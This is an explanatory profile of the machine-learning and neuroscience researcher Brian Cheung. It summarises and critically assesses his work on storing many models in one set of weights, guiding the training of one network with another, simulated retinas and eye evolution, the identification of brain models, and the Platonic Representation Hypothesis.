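# Brian Cheung: career, research and views on how neural networks represent the world

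## Career from Berkeley to MIT and San Francisco

Brian Cheung is a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience and an assistant professor of bioengineering at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). His best-known work is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper he wrote with Minyoung Huh, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, all four as equal authors. They proposed that as AI models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. On his website Cheung describes his subject more broadly: "I study intelligence in many forms: natural, artificial and collective." But much of his work is about how closely the numbers inside artificial neural networks resemble those inside other networks or the activity of a brain.

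A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by another set of numbers, its weights, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a body of data.

A tiny network might receive two numbers for each picture, the brightness of the left half and the brightness of the right half. Its first unit has weights 1 and −1, and its second has weights 0.5 and 0.5. For a picture with a bright left half (0.8) and a dark right half (0.2), the first unit gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The network's representation of the picture is the list of numbers, or vector, that it produces internally for that input, in this case (0.6, 0.5). A second network might produce (0.5, 0.6), the same two values in reverse order. Any sensible way of comparing networks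 has to treat these representations as alike, and much of Cheung's later work depends on how to make such comparisons.

### Posts and collaborators

Cheung gave his hometown as New York in a profile on the fellowship page of the chipmaker NVIDIA. He was then a doctoral student of the computational neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley. He was looking for parallels between deep learning and the human visual system, and hoped to build systems that could handle visual tasks such as navigation and planning. In 2015 he, Olshausen and two others presented a workshop paper on the hidden factors of variation that deep networks learn. A 2017 paper with Olshausen and Eric Weiss was about the fovea, the central part of the retina, where vision is sharpest. In 2018 he published with the machine-learning researcher Jascha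 Sohl-Dickstein on images that fool both people and computer vision systems, and on learning rules found by a program. He still listed Berkeley as his affiliation on papers in February 2019.

By 2023 Cheung was writing with Tomaso Poggio, co-director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT. *What if Eye...?* (2025), by Tiwary, Young and colleagues, simulates how eyes evolve. It lists Cheung under two MIT groups, CBMM and the InfoLab of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His co-authors in these years include Boris Katz and Andrei Barbu of CSAIL, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete, and Pulkit Agrawal, with whom he had worked at Berkeley.

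MIT offices gave Cheung different job titles. In *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*, published on 17 December 2025, the university called him a CBMM postdoc and an incoming assistant professor at UCSF. CSAIL called him a research scientist in *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, which another MIT department reposted five days later.

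UCSF now lists him as Assistant Professor, Bioengineering, in its School of Pharmacy, in the directory entry *Brian Cheung, PhD*. He must have started after mid-December 2025, though his own website still has the MIT address. The only publication in the UCSF entry is a 2020 paper on cardiac arrest outside hospital, which is almost certainly by a namesake. UCSF added it through an automatic search of a medical database, a method it warns can produce errors. The computer-science bibliography dblp also mixes his papers with another Brian Cheung's work on radar tracking in its entry *Brian Cheung*. The 2026 papers there that match his known collaborators include one with Isola and Sophie Wang on the representations of generated text, and one with Eghbal Hosseini, Evelina Fedorenko and Alex Williams on convergence between types of data.

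### Many models in one set of weights

Of Cheung's Berkeley work, *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) shows most plainly how he thinks about weights. It presents a method for storing several trained networks in the space of one. Networks have more weights than they need, and engineers can delete most of them after training with little loss of accuracy. Networks also suffer from catastrophic forgetting. If a network trains on one task and then on a second, the second round of training overwrites the weights that the first task relied on, and accuracy on the first task collapses. The method uses the spare capacity to reduce this forgetting.

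Each task gets a key, which the authors call its context. In the simplest version the key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to a layer. The method multiplies every weight for the task by the matching entry of the key, and then adds the results for all the tasks together:

W = W₁⊙c₁ + W₂⊙c₂ + … + W_K⊙c_K

Here W₁ to W_K are the weights for the K tasks, c₁ to c_K are the keys, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Only the sum W stays in memory. To run task k, the network multiplies W by c_k again, which restores W_k because each entry of the key is +1 or −1 and squares to 1. The weights of every other task are now multiplied by two unrelated keys, which effectively randomizes their signs, so their contributions tend to cancel one another.

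Suppose a unit has four inputs, and task A needs the weights (3, 1, 2, 2) while task B needs (−1, −2, −1, −3). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the right answers are 8 for A and −7 for B. Adding the two sets of weights gives (2, −1, 1, −1) and an output of 1, which is wrong for both tasks. Let A's key be (+1, −1, +1, −1) and B's key be (+1, +1, −1, −1).

- A's weights times A's key: (3, −1, 2, −2)
- B's weights times B's key: (−1, −2, 1, 3)
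- The stored sum: (2, −3, 3, 1)
- The sum times A's key: (2, 3, 3, −1), with an output of 7 where the right answer is 8
- The sum times B's key: (2, −3, −3, −1), with an output of −5 where the right answer is −7

The individual weights are recovered badly. For example, A's last weight comes back as −1 instead of 2. But the outputs, which the next layer uses, are close to correct. With only four inputs, the error depends a lot on chance, and a less convenient input would make it larger.

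The errors average out as a layer gets more inputs, and Cheung and colleagues worked out how fast. Each entry of a random key is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the noise averages zero. The typical size of the noise from each other task in the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of inputs to the layer. For K tasks, the relative noise power scales as (K − 1)/M. With 50 tasks, that ratio is about 0.38 for a layer with 128 inputs and about 0.02 for one with 2,048. The argument also only works if inputs vary in far fewer ways than the number of values they contain, which Cheung and colleagues regard as a mild assumption for images and speech.

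The networks don't have to be trained before they are combined. In practice, researchers apply the key to the input instead of the weights, which gives the same output, and train as usual. Cheung and his coauthors showed that a training step under one key changes the stored sum in nearly the same way as training on that task alone would, so the network can learn tasks one after another.

Their main test used a standard set of handwritten digits. Every 1,000 training steps, they shuffled the pixels of all the images in a new fixed order, and each shuffle counted as a new task. After 50 tasks, an ordinary network averaged 61.8% accuracy on the last ten, while the same network with ±1 keys averaged 97.6%. In networks with 2,048 units per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task barely changed after training on 49 others.

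Two earlier remedies for forgetting, which slow down changes to the weights that old tasks depend on, had reached 97.0% and 97.2% on this test, so the new method's advantage is in memory rather than accuracy. According to the paper, rival methods of this kind store an extra number per weight for each new task, while a ±1 key needs one per input to the layer, and a variant with complex numbers needs only one per task and still reached 97.2%. The most general version, which uses random rotations as keys, did best in small networks, but its keys take up about as much memory as a separate network would.

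The method also worked on ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network. The authors trained it on ten classes of small photographs and then on four further sets of ten classes. The plain network lost its ability to classify the first set. Giving each set its own output layer reduced this loss but did not prevent it. The network with keys lost very little, even though it used a single output layer for all five sets.

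A weakness of the method is that someone has to supply the right key. Cheung and his co-authors tested it with vaguer task information by rotating clothing images gradually and changing the key at every step. The network then had to hold 1,000 models instead of ten, and its accuracy fell but stayed above the plain network's. They left open how a network might choose its own key and how many models one set of weights can hold. On his website, Cheung summarizes the idea more bluntly than the paper does: "You can literally add a bunch of model parameters together".

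### One network as a guide for another

At MIT, Cheung's focus moved from weights to representations. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) used the internal representations of one network to steer the training of another. Cheung and Barbu were its joint senior authors. In the final version, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, Subramaniam and colleagues (2025) call a network untrainable when it performs poorly however carefully one tunes its settings. Such a network may overfit, memorising its training examples and failing on new ones, or it may fail to fit even the training examples.

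The usual fix is to change the architecture, which is the layout of units and connections. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which makes some patterns easier for it to learn than others. Researchers call such a built-in tendency an inductive bias. Cheung and his coauthors wanted to know whether one network's bias could be transferred to another without changing the layout.

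Their method, which they name guidance, involves a target network and a guide. Both receive the same batch of 256 inputs. At a series of matched layers the method computes a similarity score between the two sets of representations, and the target's training then minimises

total loss = task loss + sum over matched layers of (1 − similarity)

The guide's weights never change. The similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA uses a table of how alike the representations of every pair of inputs are, then measures how well the two tables agree. A score of 1 means they match up to scale. If the guide represents two cat pictures as similar and a truck as very different, training penalizes the target until its own table has that pattern. Because the tables have one row per input, CKA can compare layers that differ in width or in the order of their features.

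A trained guide can pass on both what it has learned and the bias of its architecture. An untrained guide has random weights, so it can pass on only the bias. The experiments tested both kinds of guide on six pairings. The image task used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. A fully connected network links every unit to every unit in the next layer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, while a transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw on many items at once.

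| Task | Target (guide) | Target alone | With trained guide | With untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | Deep fully connected (ResNet-18) | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% |
| ImageNet accuracy | Wide fully connected (ResNet-18) | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | Convolutional, no shortcut connections (ResNet-50) | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% |
| Copying a sequence, accuracy | Recurrent (transformer) | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
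| Odd or even number of ones, accuracy | Transformer (recurrent) | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |
| Predicting text, perplexity (lower is better) | Recurrent (transformer) | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |

A trained guide helped in every row. The text-prediction result is the most useful in practice. The transformer guide itself scored 34.15, so guidance closed about five sixths of the gap between the two designs. For the convolutional network, the claim that guidance closes "much of the gap" is somewhat overstated, because ResNet-50 scored 92.99% and the guided network made up roughly two fifths of the difference.

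Oddly, in the first row, an untrained ResNet-18 was a better guide for the deep fully connected network than a trained one, even though it scores 0.24% on ImageNet, no better than guessing. The same happened with copying but not in the other rows, and in two of the six rows an untrained guide gave no gain at all. The team suggests that random representations are easier to match, and their training curves mostly support this. MIT CSAIL reported that the team also tried distillation, an older technique in which one network copies another's outputs. This failed completely with an untrained teacher because random outputs contain nothing to copy.

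Subramaniam and colleagues tested whether the target network had taken on anything particular to its guide, which better scores alone would not prove. They guided one fully connected network with a ResNet and another with a vision transformer, then checked how often the two made the same mistakes. The overlap between the two guided networks matched the overlap between their guides, which is decent evidence of a real transfer. Because the training rule forced this match, it is not evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which claims that networks grow alike without such guidance.

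The researchers also switched the guide off after 150 training steps, an arbitrary number, and the deep fully connected network still did not overfit. In a variant CSAIL described, the target network first spent a few steps matching a guide on random noise, before training on any real data, and its later training also stayed stable. At least part of the trouble with such networks therefore seems to come from their starting weights, although the researchers had no direct way to calculate better ones. Even with the guide's help, the network is still poor at recognising objects. It scores 13%, far behind the 89% of an ordinary trained ResNet-18. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not tune their settings for top performance or train to the end.

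## Research on eyes and on models of the brain

Cheung's papers on eyes try to explain the form of a visual system by the task it performs and the physical limits it works under. His main paper on brain models warns that a model can score highly for similarity to the brain without working as the brain does.

### A sharp centre from a search task

The human retina sends the brain about 300,000 distinct samples of a scene, packed most densely in the fovea. In *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016) considered what would happen if the samples were evenly spaced. At the fovea's density of 120 samples per degree, they would cover a patch only 5° by 5°. Spread over one eye's whole field of view, roughly 150° across, each sample would be a quarter of a degree wide, too coarse to read the largest letters on an eye chart. A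 small, sharp region that the eye can aim is an intuitive compromise, but Cheung and his coauthors knew of no quantitative demonstration that it is the best design for any task.

Their artificial retina had 144 sensors, which started as an even 12-by-12 grid. Each sensor had a position and a width, and summed the pixels around its centre with weights that fell off in a bell curve. Narrow sensors pick up finer detail than wide ones. Earlier models of visual attention used a layout that engineers chose in advance, but in this model training adjusted the position and width of every sensor along with the network's weights.

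The network had to identify a handwritten digit placed at random in a 100-by-100-pixel image, among up to 20 fragments of other digits. It had four glimpses. After each one, a recurrent network combined the new information with information from earlier glimpses, and a small control network calculated where to move the retina next. Training penalised wrong answers at every glimpse, not just the last, so the network had to find the digit quickly.

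As training went on, the sensors near the middle became narrow and close together, while the outer ones grew wide and spread to the edges of the image. This effect was stronger when the digits varied from a third of normal size to three times normal size. This is probably because, when the spacing between sensors grows in proportion to their distance from the centre, a digit three times as large falls on sensors three times as far apart, so the network receives much the same input at either size. David Van Essen and Charles Anderson had proposed this in 1995 as a benefit of the primate retina's layout, and Cheung and his co-authors took their result as support.

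They also built a version that could zoom by enlarging or shrinking the whole grid between glimpses, an ability with no counterpart in biology. In this version the sharp centre mostly did not appear, and the sensors stayed fairly uniform.

| Retina | Error, digits of one size | Error, digits of varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, fixed even grid | 11.8% | 31.9% |
| Moves, learned grid | 5.1% | 24.4% |
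| Moves and zooms, learned grid | 4.0% | 24.1% |

The zooming model was only slightly more accurate than the one with a fovea, which suggests that a fovea and a zoom serve much the same purpose. The comparison with the fixed grid is harder to interpret because that grid covered only the central part of the image, so some of its extra errors may come from narrow coverage rather than the lack of a fovea. The zoom experiment is better evidence for the general position because the researchers removed one physical limit and the feature it was supposed to explain disappeared.

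On his website, Cheung describes this as a way to "simulate the evolution of a retina". The phrase is an analogy, since the model had no population, mutation or inheritance, only the gradual adjustment that trains any neural network. Cheung and his co-authors acknowledged that the task was very simple and left natural scenes for later work.

In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated fovea from the start and trained it to understand natural scenes. The agent learned to look where people look, such as at other people, text and objects that someone is grasping. Versions trained to search or classify scenes predicted human eye movements less well, as did versions with peripheral vision better or worse than a human's. Both the task and the eye's physical limits seem to matter here too.

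### Eyes that evolve in simulation

*What if Eye...?*, of which Cheung and Raskar were joint senior authors, replaced the analogy with simulated mutation and selection. Tiwary and colleagues put simple spherical agents into a virtual world with realistic physics and let their eyes change over generations. An agent has three groups of genes:

- Morphological genes set how many eyes it has, where they sit and how wide a view each one has.
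- Optical genes set the number of photoreceptors (light-sensing cells, in effect pixels), the size of the pupil, and the shape and refractive index of a transparent element in front of the eye.
- Neural genes set the number of units in its neural network and how many past frames the network receives.

Together these allow about 10²⁰ different designs. The genes describe the traits directly, whereas in real animals many genes influence each trait.

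Each agent starts with an untrained network and learns during its lifetime by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method driven by numerical rewards, for up to a million steps. The researchers then score the agent over six test runs. In the detection task, the agent must tell food from similar-looking poison. It gains points for approaching the food and 10 more for reaching it, and loses 10 for touching poison and 2 for hitting a wall.

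A search algorithm evolves a population of 16 agents over 50 to 100 generations, producing each new generation by varying the designs that scored higher in the last. Offspring inherit the design of their parents' eyes and network but nothing their parents learned. An eye design can therefore spread only if a new network can learn to use it in one lifetime.

**Camera-type and distributed eyes.** In the first experiment, every population descended from an agent with one eye and one photoreceptor, and only the number of eyes, their placement and the number of photoreceptors could change. Agents that had to race through a maze without hitting the walls evolved seven eyes spread around the body, each with four photoreceptors. Agents that had to pick out food evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each. These agents had 16 times as many photoreceptors in total, but a narrower view.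 The team ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

In the published results, many maze agents went through a stage with single-photoreceptor eyes all around the body, which resembles a compound eye. From about generation 15, they moved to fewer eyes with several photoreceptors each. The closest natural match is the unusual "eyelets" of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects. This differs slightly from MIT's announcement, which said that navigation tasks often led to compound eyes like those of insects. Tiwary and colleagues think true compound eyes lost out because the simulation omits some of what makes them successful, such as how they pack together and how nearby cells pool their signals.

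The second experiment, on lenses, kept the two detection eyes and at first let only the pupil change. A narrower pupil sharpens the image but makes it darker and noisier, because the amount of light falls with the square of the radius. Over the generations, the pupils shrank until the agents had nearly pinhole eyes, and then their scores stopped improving. In the January 2025 preprint, this happened at about 30% of the maximum pupil size, which would let in about 9% of the light.

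At generation 30 the researchers allowed the transparent element to change too. Performance dipped at first, since random shapes scatter light. By generation 50 the elements had become slightly convex, and they later became focusing lenses with larger pupils behind them. The best score rose from about 15 to 25 in the preprint's figures. In the published version, agents with lenses reliably found food by generation 130, while those without found it only by chance.

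The reward was not based on sharpness or lenses, so this result does show what the task favours. But the researchers had supplied an element that could become a lens, and so skipped the biological problem of how an animal grows one, perhaps through a gradual thickening of the fluid in the eye.

In the last experiment, the team varied network size and visual acuity separately. They measured acuity in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that an eye can resolve within one degree of its view. When acuity rose along with network size, performance improved with the number of network parameters N as a power law: N^0.69 for navigation, N^0.74 for detection and N^0.59 for tracking moving food. Doubling the number of parameters therefore improved performance by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. When the team kept acuity low, enlarging the network eventually stopped improving performance.

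In the preprint, Tiwary and colleagues reported that navigation agents came within 20% of top fitness with an acuity of about 0.05 cycles per degree and 8,000 parameters. Detection and tracking needed more than 0.3 cycles per degree and more than 40,000 parameters. The human fovea's 120 samples per degree correspond to 60 cycles per degree, over a hundred times the best acuity in the simulation. A longer memory for past frames could partly make up for a smaller network, although the benefit stopped at about ten frames.

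"At some point a bigger brain doesn't help the agents at all," Cheung told MIT, adding that in nature it would waste resources. The experiment did find that bigger networks stopped helping, since a network can't use detail that the eye never captured. The claim about waste is a reasonable inference from biology rather than a finding, because the scoring formula doesn't directly penalize the simulated agents for extra neurons.

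### Simulated and real evolution

The strongest argument for simulating evolution is that it lets biologists rerun the process with one factor changed, which they can't do in nature. Honeybees use the same eyes to steer and to watch other bees, so it is hard to say which need produced which feature. In the simulation, populations with the same ancestor and the same rules developed different eyes when only the task and its surroundings changed. This shows that a difference in task can be enough to produce different eye designs, at least in a simulated world like this one.

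The paper aims to recreate the general process by which vision evolved, not its historical timeline. It presents the causal links as plausible, but doesn't show that tasks caused the split in real animals. Dan-Eric Nilsson, the Lund University biologist who co-wrote the paper, went further. In Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision*, he said the team had created "artificial evolution that produces the same results as in real life".

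The simulation leaves out the effects of evolutionary history. Axios' *Mollusk eyes point to fork in evolution's path* (2024) described research on an ancient group of marine molluscs that evolved two different ways to see. Which one a species evolved may have depended on a body feature that seems unrelated to vision. Every agent in *What if Eye...?* has the same spherical body and primitive ancestor, so this kind of historical accident could not affect the outcome. Each simulated population also had a single task, while real animals have to navigate, feed and escape with one set of eyes.

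Some of the numbers also depend on the set-up. The text of the preprint gives eight navigation eyes with five photoreceptors each, and exponents of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.43, compared with 0.69, 0.74 and 0.59 in the published paper. The starting eye's field of view was 100° in the preprint and 45° in the published paper. The contrast between many weak eyes and two sharp ones appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the exact counts or exponents.

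The simulation is still an advance on earlier models. Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 that an image-forming eye could evolve in a few hundred thousand years, but their model covered only the eye's shape, as Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the work, welcomed the addition of learning and behaviour, telling O'Grady in *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that it "much more closely approximates how biology really works". The team had to decide which ingredients mattered because, as Cheung put it, "We couldn't simulate the entire universe atom-by-atom".

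### Can a similarity score identify the right model?

The eye studies use the resemblance between simulated and real eyes to suggest that similar pressures may have shaped both. Resemblance is also the usual evidence that an artificial network is a good model of the brain, but Cheung and his co-authors have been much more sceptical of it in that case.

Neuroscientists often rank such models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from the brain, including four areas of the macaque visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT). Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared 15 image-recognition networks this way. The networks had very different designs, yet their scores were similar in V2, V4 and IT, with a standard deviation below 0.03. Some networks did clearly better than others only in V1, and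 those had known properties of V1 built in.

The designs may be equally good models of the brain, or the scores may not distinguish between them. To find out, the authors replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target and tested which of six candidate networks matched it best. One candidate always had the same design as the target and, with one exception, different starting weights. If the method works, that candidate should match the target best.

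They tested two common scores, CKA (the similarity score from the guidance experiments) and linear regression. Linear regression predicts each target unit's response as a weighted sum of the responses of the candidate's units. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images not used to fit the weights.

Regression can hide a difference in design between a model and the brain. Suppose a brain cell responds only to the brightness of the left half of a picture. A model has two units, one for the left half's brightness minus the right's and one for the average of the two. Half the first unit's value plus the second's always equals the left half's brightness. For example, if the left half has a brightness of 0.8 and the right half 0.2, the sum is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The model would get a perfect score for this cell, although neither unit responds as the cell does.

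In the experiment, regression identified the correct design for most layers. But for several layers of three of the targets (VGG11, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S), a wrong design scored highest. ResNet-18 has no recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, yet the best match for some of its layers was CORnet-S, which does have them. A neuroscientist who trusted the score would have wrongly inferred that ResNet-18 used feedback. This matters because Kar and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the visual cortex relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

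CKA did better, giving the right design the highest score for every target tested. Some wrong designs came close, and the margin became clear when the researchers used every unit in the target. Real recordings capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Han and colleagues estimate that a typical dataset covers about 400 neurons across the four areas, while V1 alone has about 35 million. By their calculation, the same coverage in an artificial network would be at most 200 units per layer, far fewer than the 3,000 they used. Their targets also had none of the noise of biological recordings.

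The choice of images mattered as well. To measure it, the authors used an identifiability index:

(score of the right design − average score of the wrong designs) ÷ (sum of the two)

If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero means the score gives no information about design. Photographs and rendered objects gave higher values than images of texture and noise for every target. This was true even in early layers, which correspond to V1 and V2, the areas for which Brain-Score used texture and noise. The texture set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference. Photographs from the web worked as well as the type of images the networks were trained on, and often better.

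In a harder test, the authors left out the exact design and tried to identify only its general type. Many researchers want to know whether the brain does something like attention, the central operation in transformers, or something more like convolution. The authors compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. The two families' scores showed no statistically significant difference for 15 target layers with CKA and for 10 with regression. Scores within each family varied so much that the answer could depend on which networks a researcher tested.

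Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the macaque brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. Since even a network with the same design as its target scored no higher, seeking better scores is unlikely to lead to a better design. They recommended using more natural images, more recorded neurons, separate checks against anatomy, and stimuli made to tell particular designs apart. For instance, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing would help distinguish a densely connected network from one with local connections.

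Cheung puts the conclusion more strongly on his website, where he writes that if we had "a perfect model of the brain, we probably wouldn't know it". The experiments support a narrower claim. The right design usually scored highest, but sometimes a wrong one did, even though the conditions were much better than any neuroscientist has.

### The reply from brain modellers

Other tests have since found similar problems. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used simulated human judgements instead of brain recordings. Even with millions of trials, their method identified the model that had produced the data less than 80% of the time. More flexible fitting improved predictions but made rival models harder to tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* used artificial images that a network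 represents in the same way as a natural one. People recognised the images from some networks much better than those from others, but Brain-Score results did not account for most of this variation.

Defenders of the benchmarks have mostly been responding to a different critic, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who with his colleagues wants models that explain human vision as well as predict data about it. Members of the Brain-Score community argued in *Let's move forward* (2023) that the field needs a common way to evaluate models, and said they were adding more comparisons with humans. Golan and colleagues (2023) called the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a "false dichotomy", since both test a model's predictions. Han and colleagues would not disagree with much of this, as they called ranking by neural data a first step and criticized what people infer from the ranks.

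A more direct way to judge the scores is to compare them with how well one animal's brain predicts another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes this as the minimum standard for a model. Models still fall short of it on many current measures, so there is room for meaningful improvement, which weakens Han and colleagues' suggestion that the scores are close to their ceiling. However, the paper's examples come from the frontal cortex, the auditory cortex and language areas, while Han and colleagues based their suggestion on the visual cortex.

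*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) is the best reply because it replaces the part of the method that causes the trouble, ordinary regression, which can combine a model's units in any proportions that help. The new method allows only the strictest set of transformations that can still map one real animal's responses onto another's. It also requires the model to predict the brain and the brain to predict the model, so a model can't succeed just by containing a huge number of features. The method closely matched the same brain area across animals while keeping different areas distinct. The paper concludes that predicting the brain well doesn't inherently conflict with finding the right mechanism. It also reports new evidence for one type of model, in which units are arranged on a sheet as neurons are in the cortex.

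If they are right, the failures of 2023 were partly due to loose fitting, which a better score can correct. But although the stricter method can tell V1 from IT, it may not be able to tell convolution from attention within one area. The substitution test that Han, Poggio and Cheung devised would be a good way to find out.

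## The claim that AI models converge on one representation

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Cheung began meeting regularly with Minyoung Huh, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola to discuss how AI models' representations might change as the models grew. Huh was then a graduate student in Isola's lab at MIT. Larger networks with more training data were getting better at many tasks at once, but researchers could not explain why. "Everyone in AI research was going through an existential life crisis," Huh recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). A year after they began meeting, the four decided to write a paper arguing that different models come to represent the world in similar ways.

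To support this claim, the researchers had to compare models with little in common. Two networks trained on the same photographs may become alike because both learned the quirks of that collection. This is less likely if they were trained on different photographs, and least likely if one was trained on photographs and the other on text.

Three of the four already had a reason to expect large networks to resemble one another. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), with Cheung, Pulkit Agrawal and Isola among the authors, found that networks with more layers tend to produce simpler representations. They measured simplicity by effective rank, which is high when a set of representations varies equally in many independent directions and low when a few directions dominate. If s stands for the strength of each direction, scaled so that all the strengths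 add up to 1, then

effective rank = −Σ s log s

Two directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 0.69, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The researchers drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks of up to 16 layers, and the deeper networks had lower effective ranks even before training. The pattern remained after training, even when a random search replaced the usual training method. However, very deep networks failed to fit some complicated linear functions that shallow ones fitted perfectly. The researchers claimed only that the representations were simple, not necessarily the function that the whole network computes.

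### The hypothesis and its measure

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different data, goals and modalities (types of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Here the shadows are the pictures and sentences in the training data, and the objects are the events in the world that produced them.

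Other researchers had already suggested that all successful networks might represent their inputs in the same way. They called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues add that the networks converge on a model of reality. Their experiments test whether different networks have similar representations, but they support the claim about reality mainly with a theoretical argument.

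The experiments use a mutual nearest-neighbour score. The researchers give two models the same n inputs and, for each input, list the k others whose representations are closest to it in each model. The score is the share of the list that the two models have in common, averaged over all the inputs:

score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A(i) and B(i) are the two models' lists for input i, and |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of entries in both lists. When one model processes pictures and the other processes text, a picture and its caption count as the same input.

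With five captioned pictures and k set to 2, a vision model might group the pictures by colour and shape, while a language model might group the captions by the kind of thing they describe.

| Input | Closest two, vision model | Closest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | orange, apple | tennis ball, apple | 1/2 |
| Orange | basketball, apple | lemon, apple | 1/2 |
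| Apple | orange, lemon | lemon, orange | 2/2 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, apple | orange, apple | 1/2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, apple | basketball, apple | 1/2 |

The average is 0.6, but random lists would average 0.5, because each list picks two of the four other inputs. With k neighbours and n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1). The main 2024 experiment used 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, so its chance score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Two unrelated models would share roughly one neighbour for every ten inputs.

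The score depends only on close neighbours. CKA, the measure from Cheung's guidance experiments, also depends on how each model relates unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Their evidence therefore supports growing agreement about which things are most alike much more strongly than agreement about how everything is arranged.

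### Vision models and language models compared

The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Seventeen of the models were transformers trained in several ways, and 61 were ResNets, including one with random weights. To measure ability, the researchers tested every model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance on it. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The weak models differed from the strong ones and also from each other.

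Competence may not be the whole explanation. Many of the ResNets were trained on synthetic images, some of which look little like photographs, while the test used photographs of real places. Models trained on similar data would probably agree more on this kind of test, regardless of their ability.

The comparison between vision and language models avoids this problem. Huh gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to five types of vision model, in several sizes, and the pictures' captions to 11 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The researchers judged the language models by how well they predicted text from the web.

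The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. But the scores only reached 0.16, meaning that on average the two models shared about 1.6 of an input's ten closest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

The result depends on some choices in the method. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. For random lists, this would add only a few thousandths, so it can't explain a score of 0.16. They also had to average a language model's representations over all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the caption. The last token's representation alone, which the model uses to predict the next word, gave no strong match.

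CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with text, matched the language models best. Its score fell after further training to classify photographs, as one would expect if the text had caused the extra similarity. The other vision models were trained without captions, which makes their rising scores more interesting.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models closer to the vision model DINOv2 scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This is weak evidence that the similarity itself is useful, because a generally better language model would be both closer to DINOv2 and better at the tests. Experiments that join two networks are more informative. The paper cites a 2022 study by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer. The combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them, which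 would be hard if the two models organised information in unrelated ways.

The paper also cites the resemblance between networks and brains as evidence, although Han, Poggio and Cheung had shown a year earlier that such comparisons can be misleading.

### Three possible causes

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why models might converge.

Each additional task a network must perform rules out some representations. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can discard colour and number. If it must also name colours and count objects, it has to keep both, so fewer representations will work. Predicting the next word in text from across the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.

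**More capacity.** If a single best representation exists and different training goals lead to it, larger networks are more likely to reach it, even if their architectures differ. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks can end up with different approximations.

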